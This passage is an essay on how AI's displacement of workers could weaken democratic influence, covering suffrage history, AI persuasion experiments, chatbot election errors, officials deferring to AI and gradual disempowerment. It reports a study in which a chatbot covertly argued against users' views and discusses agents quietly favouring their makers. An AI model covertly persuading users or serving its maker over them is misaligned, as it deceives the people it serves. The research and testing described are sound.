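The revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany may have had a similar effect abroad. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Fear of revolution could explain these reforms, but so could the spread of democratic ideas.

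Workers seem to have been particularly effective protesters. Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups dominated mass campaigns against governments around the world between 1900 and 2006. Countries were more likely to become democratic after campaigns led by industrial workers or the urban middle class than after other campaigns, and the evidence was clearest for industrial workers. These workers could shut down production and often already had unions. But they were also more numerous in industrialising countries, which may have been heading towards democracy for other reasons.

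Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. He cites research that found little relationship between gun ownership and democracy, and notes that Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and Robinson, because the threats they consider include strikes and demonstrations, which do not require guns. Von Knebel also focuses on transitions that rulers started or helped along and leaves out revolutions, so his review probably understates the importance of revolt.

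### Votes for soldiers

Military technology has sometimes made ordinary people more valuable to their rulers. In Carvalho's example, Japan's samurai trained for years with the sword but were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. In the nineteenth century, railways let governments move and feed armies of millions. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful.

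The right to vote spread rapidly around the First World War. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, reports that about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and votes for all men in 1914, rising to 42%, or 28 countries, just after the war. Governments often promised or passed voting reforms to keep the support of parties that represented poorer people, according to 1914-1918-online's *Governments, Parliaments and Parties*. Governments also needed munitions, and Macmillan's *The Social Impact*, part of a history textbook, describes how the demand for workers gave unions a real part in government decisions.

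The increase was only partly a reward for service. The war also destroyed the German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies, and some of the new democracies, such as Czechoslovakia, did not exist as states before the war.

In *Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues test the connection more directly. They find that conscription made governments more likely to give more men the vote, but only in wartime, when the conscripts were serving. They find no connection between conscription and other democratic reforms, and no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from coups.

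This pattern fits better with a bargain, in which men who had to risk their lives for the state received a say in how it was run, than with elites fearing a revolt by armed conscripts. Elites who feared revolt should also have made other concessions, such as introducing elections where there were none or ending a monarch's control over who governed. A government with autonomous weapons would not need to offer that bargain. But most democracies have gone without large conscript armies for decades, so people do not quickly lose the vote when the original reason for it disappears.

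### Equality, skills and ideas

Boix offers a different explanation, based on the kind of workers factories needed. Early factories broke skilled crafts into simple tasks, and the skilled share of American manufacturing workers fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Wages were low and inequality was high, so property owners expected voters to demand heavy redistribution. Then electricity and the assembly line created demand for people who could read instructions and repair machines. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 by 1924. As incomes became more equal, the rich had less to fear from elections. Boix argues that neither wars nor unions can explain why incomes became more equal.

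He supports this with data on income, inequality and political systems from 1900 to 2017. Democracy was more common in richer and more equal countries, even after he allowed for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. Inequality also did less harm to democracy in richer countries.

The timing is a problem for this theory as an explanation of how people first won the vote. France gave all men the vote in 1848, well before the assembly line. In England and Wales, the richest tenth still received almost half of all income in 1914. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, before most of the fall in inequality.

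Boix's theory does better at explaining which democracies survived. Just after the First World War, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men. In 1940 only 13 countries did, because many of the 28 had lost their democracies or their independence. Democracy lasted much better in rich countries after the Second World War, when wages were rising and incomes were becoming more equal. War and unrest may therefore have helped people win the vote, while prosperity and equality helped them keep it. How people keep the vote is the more important question for countries that are already democracies.

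On this view, AI could widen inequality, and companies that hired few people might oppose public spending on health and education, which earlier employers accepted partly because it gave them better workers. But faster growth would leave more money to compensate those who lost out, and voters could remove politicians who failed to do so. Boix concludes that democracy is unlikely to break down in rich countries. He is less optimistic about poorer ones, which could lose industries as automated factories move closer to their customers.

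Ideas matter too, and they are the hardest cause to measure. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, although women had neither served as soldiers nor threatened revolution. They had organised huge petitions and persuaded enough men that excluding them was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson's model can also account for ideas, since people who believe in a cause will take risks for it that they would not take for money. A belief that everyone deserves a vote could outlast the economic conditions in which it spread, but there is no good way to estimate for how long.

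### Bargaining before the machines arrive

Workers who expect to lose bargaining power can try to use it to win protective rules while they still have it. In October 2024 about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. After three days their employers offered to raise pay by 62% over six years, and the workers went back. The two sides reached a deal on automation in January 2025. Their contract, which runs until 2030, rules out fully automated ports and protects jobs when employers bring in partly automated equipment.

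Hollywood's screenwriters had to strike for much longer, with about 11,500 of them stopping work for 148 days in 2023. Under the contract they won, a studio cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay by treating AI-generated text as a writer's work. It also cannot require writers to use AI, and it must tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios may train AI on the writers' scripts.

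The difference in length probably reflects how quickly each strike hurt. Ships need dockworkers to unload them, and closing a coast's ports delays thousands of businesses within days. Studios had finished programmes to show and could save money for a while by pausing production. A studio with an AI that wrote acceptable scripts could wait even longer.

Like the extension of the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, these agreements turn a temporary threat into a rule that outlasts it, but they last for a much shorter time. The writers' contract ran for three years, and when such a contract ends, workers have to bargain again with whatever leverage they have left. Neither contract helps people who have not yet entered the trade, or anyone whose job has no union. Similar protections in law would cover more people and would not expire, though a later government could repeal them.

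### Keeping people in the police and the army

A law could also preserve the power to refuse orders. It could require the police and armed forces to keep a minimum number of human staff, and to put any machine that can use force under the control of those staff. The machines would not work without them, and courts would protect staff who refused an unlawful order.

The number of human operators matters as much as the principle of requiring them. If 20 operators could control every police robot in a capital city, a ruler would need only 20 loyal people. Finding 5,000 would be much harder, especially if they came from all parts of the country and went home to their neighbours after work. The law would also have to cover the technicians who maintain and update the machines, since they could otherwise bypass the operators.

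Human staff would not always refuse. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how officials in Rwanda recruited ordinary people to take part in the 1994 genocide by offering money, food and land, and threatening those who held back. A staffing rule makes refusal possible, but whether people refuse depends on their training, who recruits them and whether they trust the courts to protect them.

Military competition is the main obstacle to requiring human crews. Autonomous weapons can react faster than people, and no soldier dies when one is destroyed. Von Knebel expects growing public pressure to use such weapons to save soldiers' lives, and expects autocracies to have fewer scruples about them. A democracy that insisted on human crews could lose a war to a country that did not.

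The police face much less of this pressure because they do not fight other countries' police. The main cost of applying the rule to them would be wages, though a government losing tax revenue might be tempted to save that money, and voters might want faster machines if criminals were using AI. A country could therefore set strict staffing rules for the police and looser ones for the army, and forbid the army to use autonomous weapons at home. Citizens would then have to rely on the army to obey the ban. Rival states could instead agree to keep human crews, but each would need a way to check that the others' weapons could not operate without people, and a software update could remove that restriction overnight.

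## Whether votes still steer policy

The strongest objection to the idea that people lose influence when nobody needs their work is that a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Pensioners are the best example. Most of them do little paid work, yet politicians rarely risk angering them. In 1988 the US Congress added benefits to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged better-off pensioners extra to pay for them. Pensioners protested so fiercely that Congress repealed most of the law a year later. In 2005 President George W. Bush, newly re-elected, proposed moving part of people's Social Security contributions into private accounts. The plan never came to a vote, even though his own party controlled Congress.

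The political scientist Andrea Campbell found that in the 1950s older Americans took part in politics less than younger adults did, and that this changed as Social Security grew. A reliable pension gave them time and money for politics, and a shared benefit to defend. A government income for people whom AI had replaced could have the same effect.

But pensioners have advantages that those people might lack. Many own their homes and have savings. AARP, their main lobbying group in the United States, has tens of millions of members. A politician who cuts pensions also angers pensioners' working children, who would have to help support their parents.

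The rules that protect the vote may also depend on citizens' leverage. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes and perhaps revolt. A right to vote can disappear in practice while it remains in the constitution. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced literacy and property tests. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the vote because of race, was in force the whole time.

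But in Louisiana, neither economic leverage nor a written right to vote kept Black workers from losing their votes. The state's plantations depended on their labor, yet when thousands of sugar workers went on strike in 1887, white vigilantes killed dozens of them. Economic leverage protects people's votes only if they can use it safely, and a written right also has to be enforced.

Even a secure vote changes policy only if people turn out, work out what they want and elect somebody who offers it, and the government then carries it out.

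### Turning out

In the 2024 US presidential election, about 75% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with 48% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. People who lost their jobs to AI would be a powerful group of voters if they turned out at the same rate as pensioners, but research on unemployment gives mixed evidence on whether they would.

In 1982, Steven Rosenstone concluded from a census survey and turnout figures from many elections that unemployed Americans were less likely to vote. He argued that people in financial trouble put their energy into getting by. In 2014, however, Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found that high unemployment raised turnout. Both could be right, since losing a job may discourage someone from voting but anger neighbours who fear they are next.

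Kerwin Charles and Melvin Stephens found that when jobs and wages improved in American counties, fewer people voted in elections for governor, but turnout in presidential elections did not change. They explain this by arguing that busy people have less time to follow politics, which matters most in elections that get little publicity. If they are right, people without jobs might become better informed voters.

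The closest thing to a study of permanent mass joblessness is Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel's research in the early 1930s on Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had almost unlimited free time but did less with it. They lost interest in politics, which had once been lively there, and borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They were also very poor, so it is hard to separate the effects of joblessness from those of poverty.

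How the state pays people also seems to affect whether they vote. Joe Soss compared Americans on disability insurance, which people earn through their work record, with parents on cash welfare, whose caseworkers had much more power over them. Parents on welfare learned that complaining to the agency was pointless or risky, and they came to see the whole government the same way. They were less likely to vote than people on disability insurance. Two governments could therefore pay displaced workers the same amount and end up with very different electorates. A payment that arrives automatically, as a pension does, would probably keep more people voting than one that an official can stop.

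### Forming a view

AI is now better at changing people's minds in a typed conversation than the best human persuaders tested against it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for hours.

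| Persuader | Rise in agreement, compared with a chat about something else |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage came from writing more text, faster. Its average reply was 294 words long and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

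When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. A campaign could get around this fading by talking to voters just before they vote. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models also persuade people more than standard campaign advertisements do (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

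All these participants agreed to a conversation in which someone tried to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their own view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

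The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from no effect. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The chatbot rarely had occasion to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the people with the altered version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but the share still reached only 60%. Low exposure can't fully explain the weak effect. Even assuming the arguments affected only the people who saw them, the effect on those people was less than a sixth of that of the open conversation. Passing remarks apparently persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

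This is reassuring about secret persuasion by AI companies, at least on a policy that few people bring up. It is less reassuring about elections, because a voter who asks an assistant to compare two candidates gives it an opportunity to persuade her. A one-point shift would also be enough to decide a close election. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign can use the best models, the companies that supply them could gain power by deciding which positions the models will argue for. They also say that cheap persuasion could help small charities and local activists compete with rich opponents.

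Chatbots can also mislead voters when no one is trying to persuade them. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers asked seven AI services common questions from voters. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to make a mistake such as missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. When researchers asked in Spanish, 32% of the questions about voting got no usable answer, compared with 14% in English.

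NPR reported in November that Anthropic thought some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that the ordinary website gave similar results. A separate test in ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English could seriously mislead a voter. The chatbot Muse Spark gave the wrong election date in two answers.

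Companies can fix these mistakes, for instance by referring every question about deadlines to the official election website. Lionel Page sees both good and bad possibilities for AI in politics. In his good scenario, ordinary citizens use it to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements. Politicians who expect an immediate check might make fewer dubious claims. In 2016, activists in Brazil started a project whose software, Rosie, looks through the expenses of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones.

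Some evidence supports this hope. Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which researching political questions with AI improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones about as much as an ordinary internet search did. Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues in which nearly 2,900 young people without a party discussed their priorities with a chatbot designed to give voting advice, and learned a lot about where the parties stood. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time.

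People also form political views by talking to each other, and they speak less freely if the government may be listening. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, about one for every 60 people. In the bad scenario that Page describes, a totalitarian state uses AI to watch everyone at a fraction of the Stasi's cost. A secret ballot would still hide how somebody voted, but a government that could read citizens' conversations with their chatbots could probably work it out.

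### Electing someone who offers a remedy

People who lose out to machines change how they vote. In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in US local labour markets where industry was more exposed to robots, even after they allowed for other explanations such as foreign trade. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect on voters could have changed the result.

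A comparison between places can't show whether displaced workers or their worried neighbours changed their votes. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig therefore studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to how much robots have affected them, because someone who lost a car plant job to a robot may now work in a warehouse. So the researchers used characteristics such as age and education to estimate which job each person would probably have had before robots spread. They measured each person's exposure by combining that estimate with how easily machines could do the job and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes such as nativism.

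Economic loss pushes people towards different parties. A review in *Climate of Hate* cites research on the German election of 1932, when unemployed voters tended towards extreme parties, including both the Nazis and the Communists. What displaced workers get for their votes depends on the proposals of the parties they turn to.

So far, few parties propose to compensate them. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for discussion of AI and work, and classified the responses speakers proposed.

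| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Encouraging AI and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income | 2.3% |

Radical-right parties mostly welcome AI, as the mainstream right does, even though workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. The clearest demands for restriction come from the radical left. Governing parties are also keener on AI than opposition parties, which suggests that some critics might soften if they won power.

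The debate covered by these figures has barely begun. Even in 2026, fewer than 1% of the speeches dealt with AI and work, and parties have little reason to promise compensation for job losses that have not happened yet. They could change their programmes quickly if millions of voters lost their jobs. For now, though, workers who vote against the establishment because they lost their jobs to automation may be electing a party that favours more of it.

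### From election results to policy

Elected politicians may still ignore what most people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of this in 2014. They collected 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They compared the views of middle-income people with those of people richer than 90% of the population, and with the positions of major interest groups.

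The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. Once Gilens and his co-author accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of people with middle incomes made almost no difference.

Critics point out that affluent and middle-income citizens usually want the same thing, which makes it hard to tell who influences policy. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed about 90% of the time. On the 185 proposals where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns similarly argued that people in the middle would mostly get the policies they wanted even if politicians listened only to the rich.

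The agreement between middle-income and affluent Americans is some comfort today, but it could be fragile. An American at the 90th percentile is typically a well-paid employee, such as an engineer or a hospital manager, who also worries about unemployment and health insurance. The two groups may agree largely because both live on wages. If AI made some people rich through ownership and left everyone else without work, their interests could diverge, and it would become clear how much influence people in the middle have on their own.

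The gap exists outside America too. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared policies with public opinion across Europe and concluded that policy matches the preferences of the rich slightly more closely. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that policy in Germany also follows the preferences of better-off citizens, although German parties depend much less on private donors than American ones. Campaign money is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Most politicians in both countries are graduates who have rarely had a low-paid job, and they may share the outlook of people like themselves.

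Few studies test directly whether leverage at work makes votes count for more. The best evidence comes from unions. Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller matched the opinions of 223,000 Americans with votes in the House of Representatives. Where union membership was one standard deviation higher, representatives were six to eight percentage points more responsive to poor constituents. Part of this may come from the threat of strikes, but unions also register voters, endorse candidates and give money to campaigns. People without jobs could organise to do the same, as pensioners have, but they would lack a workplace where they meet every day.

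AI might also remove one of the reasons governments favour business. Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that elected politicians look after companies even when nobody lobbies them, because voters punish governments when firms stop investing and jobs disappear. A company that employs almost nobody can't threaten to cut jobs, but it can still threaten to take its tax payments elsewhere, so the change would help voters only where the government had other sources of revenue.

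### When officials defer to AI

Elections choose the people at the top of a government, who then need officials to carry out their decisions. Many elected governments fail to keep their promises because they lack planners, inspectors or engineers. AI could strengthen voters' influence by doing this work cheaply. But voters would lose influence if officials began to accept an AI's recommendations on matters that elected politicians used to decide.

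Officials could defer to AI for good reasons. As an invented example, suppose an official who judges whether bridges are safe is right 85% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 10,000 bridges, they would disagree on 1,850, and the AI would be right on 1,425 of those. If the AI improved to 99%, they would disagree on 1,570, and the AI would be right on 1,485. An official who cared about safety would overrule the AI less and less, and one who did would have to explain her decision if the bridge fell down.

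Deciding which clinic to close is partly a question of values, because it depends on how much weight to give an old man's longer bus journey against a shorter wait for surgery somewhere else. An AI can recommend a closure only if somebody has set those weights or it has picked them up in training. If elected politicians set the weights in public, voters can change the weights by replacing the politicians. If a minister just asks the AI for the best plan and signs it, votes have little influence on the decision, even though the minister could legally have refused.

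Governments have already let automated systems make bad decisions for years. In 2015 Australia began using one to claim back welfare payments. It took people's yearly income from tax records, assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight, and sent out debt notices based on the result. The government unlawfully claimed money from more than 400,000 people before it abandoned the method in 2019, and voters re-elected the same coalition twice in that time. The system used simple arithmetic rather than advanced AI, and ministers had approved it. But its victims were under 3% of the electorate, and courts and journalists did more to stop it than elections did.

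In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about how far society should hand decisions over to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems once they are safe. She cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. He had also said that people should stay in charge of many things even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency.

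Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd", but Axios stood by its report. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build.

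In public, all three men say that people should stay in control of government. Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it is easier to apply to cars than to public administration. Listing clinics to close and drafting a budget are both tasks. A government could hand over many such tasks, each for a good reason, without ever deciding to let AI govern. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will no longer understand finance or politics. If a minister can't explain a decision, voters can hardly hold the minister responsible for it.

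One safeguard would be to require a named, elected person to approve and publish the goals and trade-offs that any government AI uses. Officials could also keep making a random sample of decisions without AI, so that the government retains people who can make these decisions themselves and notice when the AI's answers drift. This would cost money and lead to some worse decisions. It would be most worthwhile in areas such as welfare, policing and planning, where people disagree about values as well as facts.

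### Elected local government

Myerson argues that AI threatens to concentrate power in a way that could undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen their local foundations. His earlier work on federalism explains why local elections matter. If voters believe that all politicians are corrupt, they have no reason to replace a bad president, because they expect the next one to be just as bad. The president then has no reason to behave well. But if mayors and governors are elected too, and have real budgets, one of them can earn a reputation for governing honestly and then run for national office. This gives voters a better alternative, and the president has to compete with it.

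This mechanism is especially relevant here because it doesn't depend on whether voters have jobs. It also gives ordinary people more chances to enter politics, since running for a town council costs far less than running for a national parliament.

Local government can also give residents leverage over AI companies, because a data centre requires land, electricity and usually permission to build. In a poll that Castro cites, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Where a council has the power to refuse, its voters can bargain over electricity bills or a share of the revenue, even if none of them could get a job there. But a company can go to another town, so councils would do better if they agreed on minimum terms or if a national law set them.

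Local democracy has weaknesses of its own. In many American cities, fewer than a third of eligible voters take part in elections for mayor. Local elites can capture a small government more easily than a large one, and state and local officials kept Black citizens from voting in Louisiana. Strong local government therefore needs national courts that protect voting rights. It also needs a secure share of national tax revenue, because a town whose residents have lost their wages can't raise much money itself.

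*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) also recommends participatory budgeting, in which residents decide directly how to spend part of a public budget. Brazilian cities began doing this in 1989. Sónia Gonçalves found that cities that adopted it spent a larger share of their budgets on sanitation and health, and fewer infants died there. These cities may have been better run anyway, but the result is encouraging because the residents who benefited most were poor and had little economic power.

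### Limits on money in politics

If income moves from workers to the owners of AI, so does the money available for political campaigns. In 2025 AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of American political committees that favours light regulation of AI, with more than $100 million in commitments. Bell and Korinek propose public funding for campaigns and stricter limits on officials moving into jobs in the industries they regulated.

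Since 2017 Seattle has sent residents four publicly funded vouchers worth $25 each, which they can give to candidates in city elections. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimate that the vouchers increased the number of donors by about 350% and candidates by 86%, and that sitting council members lost more often. A resident without a job gets as many vouchers as a software engineer, so the scheme partly restores the equality that the vote is supposed to provide.

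Vouchers do not stop anyone else from spending. Since 2010 the US Supreme Court has held that the government can't limit what companies spend on political advertising independently of a candidate. If every adult in a city of 600,000 adults used all four vouchers, candidates would receive $60 million, but a few AI companies could easily match that. Countries that can legally cap election spending would benefit more from public funding than the United States would. But the German evidence suggests that even strict rules would leave some of the gap in influence between rich and poor.

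### AI agents that act for citizens

Rich people and companies have always been able to hire somebody to read draft laws, find the relevant official and argue their case. AI agents could do this for everybody. The bus mechanic whose clinic is due to close could ask an agent to read the health authority's 400-page plan, check its travel-time figures, find other patients who object and prepare a legal challenge. She would still have to decide what she wanted, but she would no longer need a lawyer to find out the deadline for objecting.

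If everyone's AI agent writes to the government, officials may stop reading. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. AI makes it much easier to produce fake comments that look different from one another and sound sincere. Governments that want to hear from citizens' agents would need to confirm that each agent represents one real person, without revealing that person's opinions to the state. Officials could then count how many residents hold a view and use AI to find arguments they had not considered.

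The agent also has to be loyal to its user, a condition Lionel Page sets for both politics and shopping. An agent made by a company that wants to build a data centre might fight a clinic closure very well but oppose the data centre slightly less effectively, and its user would probably never notice. Independent testers could check for this by giving the same agent hundreds of similar cases, some of which affect its maker's interests, and comparing how well it handles each. A public body or a members' organisation such as a union could also run its own agents, using models that anyone can download and inspect.

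## How one loss of influence leads to another, and how to measure it

If a city's bus company automates half its depot, the mechanics it lays off lose their wages, nearby shops lose customers, and the mechanics' union loses dues. With less money for the next election, the union may fail to stop the council from cutting support for people out of work, which would leave the former mechanics with even less to spend. In this way, one loss of influence can lead to another. But the layoffs could also anger enough voters to make the council raise that support, which would restore some of the mechanics' spending power.

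### One loop, link by link

There is good evidence that people spend less when they lose their wages. Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel used bank records to follow Americans who had lost their jobs. These people cut their spending by about 6% when they became unemployed and by roughly another 12% when their unemployment benefits ran out.

Union funds fall almost automatically when members lose their jobs. In an invented example, a union whose 10,000 members each earn $60,000 and pay 1.5% of it in dues collects $9 million a year. If half of them lose their jobs, it collects $4.5 million. Union members fell from about 20% of American employees in 1983 to about 10% now, but AI did not cause that decline.

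Weaker unions seem to change policy. James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders to study state "right-to-work" laws, which let people in unionised workplaces stop paying the union. After a state passed such a law, turnout fell by two to three percentage points, unions gave less to Democratic candidates, and state policy became more conservative. This is fairly strong evidence, though it comes from one country where unions mostly support one party.

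The next link, from corporate influence to less redistribution, is mostly conjecture. Nobody has shown that AI investors' campaign money has reduced redistribution anywhere. When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work in 2020, redistribution increased. Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, and poverty fell from about 12% to 9% on a Census Bureau measure that counts government aid. But people expected that emergency to end, and politicians may find it easier to vote for temporary payments than permanent ones.

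The total loss depends on how strong this political response is. Suppose people lose $100 of income, and each dollar lost leads, through politics, to a further loss of g dollars. If g is below 1, the total loss is $100/(1 − g).

| Political response to each dollar lost | g | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| People lose another 90 cents | 0.9 | $1,000 |
| People lose another 30 cents | 0.3 | $143 |
| Nothing changes | 0 | $100 |
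| Voters win back 50 cents | −0.5 | $67 |

If g is 1 or more, the losses keep growing. Nobody has measured g, and it could be negative in one country and positive in another. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse, so that in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) notes that rising inequality can cause political instability, which limits further automation and so could act as a brake.

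### Why the economy, the state and culture may fail together

People often use one part of society to repair another. Voters make governments regulate factories, and journalists expose ministers who take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this might stop working. AI could replace people in companies, ministries and newsrooms at around the same time, leaving no part able to repair the rest. Power in one part also brings power in the others. And when people rely on one part to make up for a loss in another, they become more dependent on the first.

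The best-developed criticism of this is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post by the AI researcher Tom Davidson that several of Kulveit's co-authors answered. Davidson argues that if people still have most of the money, they will also keep control of culture, because AI may make the films and songs but people will choose which ones to pay for. Kulveit replied that culture largely determines what people want, so their choices are not a reliable check on it.

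Another participant recalled that French aristocrats read Voltaire, who attacked their privileges, because few writers were as witty. AI could make witty writing plentiful. Even a group with 1% of the money might then produce work as entertaining as anyone's, and readers could choose work that took their own side. This is a good reason to doubt that whoever pays for the most content will win every argument, if readers can find the alternatives.

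### The shifted burden

Redistribution could replace lost wages in full and still leave people in a weaker position. Suppose a household receives $4,000 a month, $3,600 from wages and $400 from the state. After automation, it earns $400 and receives $3,600 from the state. Its income is the same, but if the government cuts payments by a quarter, the household now loses $900 a month instead of $100.

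The household also has less to fall back on. One of Kulveit's co-authors points out that somebody who loses her savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses her pension might. Kulveit describes the state as becoming "more load-bearing". Davidson asks why, since people already depend on the state to enforce contracts and protect property. Wages do depend on the state too, but a government today loses tax revenue and output if it lets wages collapse, whereas it saves money if it cuts benefits for people it does not need.

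People who live on the same public budget may also turn against each other. David Duvenaud, another co-author, argued this in an interview with Rob Wiblin that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in 2026. When people produce their own income, one person's success need not hurt another. But if 10 million people share a fixed $20 billion a month equally, each gets $2,000, and if a quarter of them win an extra $500, each of the others loses about $167. The government also has to decide whose needs or way of life deserve more. Duvenaud admits that recipients could campaign together for a larger total, and American pensioners have done this very successfully.

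Davidson suggests giving everyone capital, funded by taxes on AI, and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on the government's annual budget. They would still need the state to protect their property, but confiscating what people already own is usually harder than failing to renew a payment.

### Who would still have power

Davidson objects more broadly that the loss of wages would not leave humanity poor. If AI systems earn no wages, their income goes to their owners, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax away more than half of those wages. Davidson thinks that if researchers solve alignment, a future in which all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

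This is a reasonable reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it does not help the bus mechanic much. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital, and he agrees that states will have less reason to look after everyone else. The richest 10% of US households already own about 90% of company shares.

Owning property may not be enough either. One of Kulveit's co-authors noted in the exchange that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That barrier disappears when a company sells shares to the public, but earlier investors may have made much of the profit by then. Duvenaud compares future owners to English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. He also mentions kings, who went from holding absolute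 power to being figureheads. A participant in the forum exchange objects that kings gave up power after rebellions and beheadings, which resembles a violent AI takeover more than a gradual one. The aristocrats are the better comparison, since many kept their estates while the economy grew around them.

Large majorities could also use the law to protect themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for holding AI agents legally responsible, argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that strikes, boycotts and votes all depend on human labour being scarce. This is true of strikes but too strong for votes, since pensioners still have influence as voters even though most no longer work.

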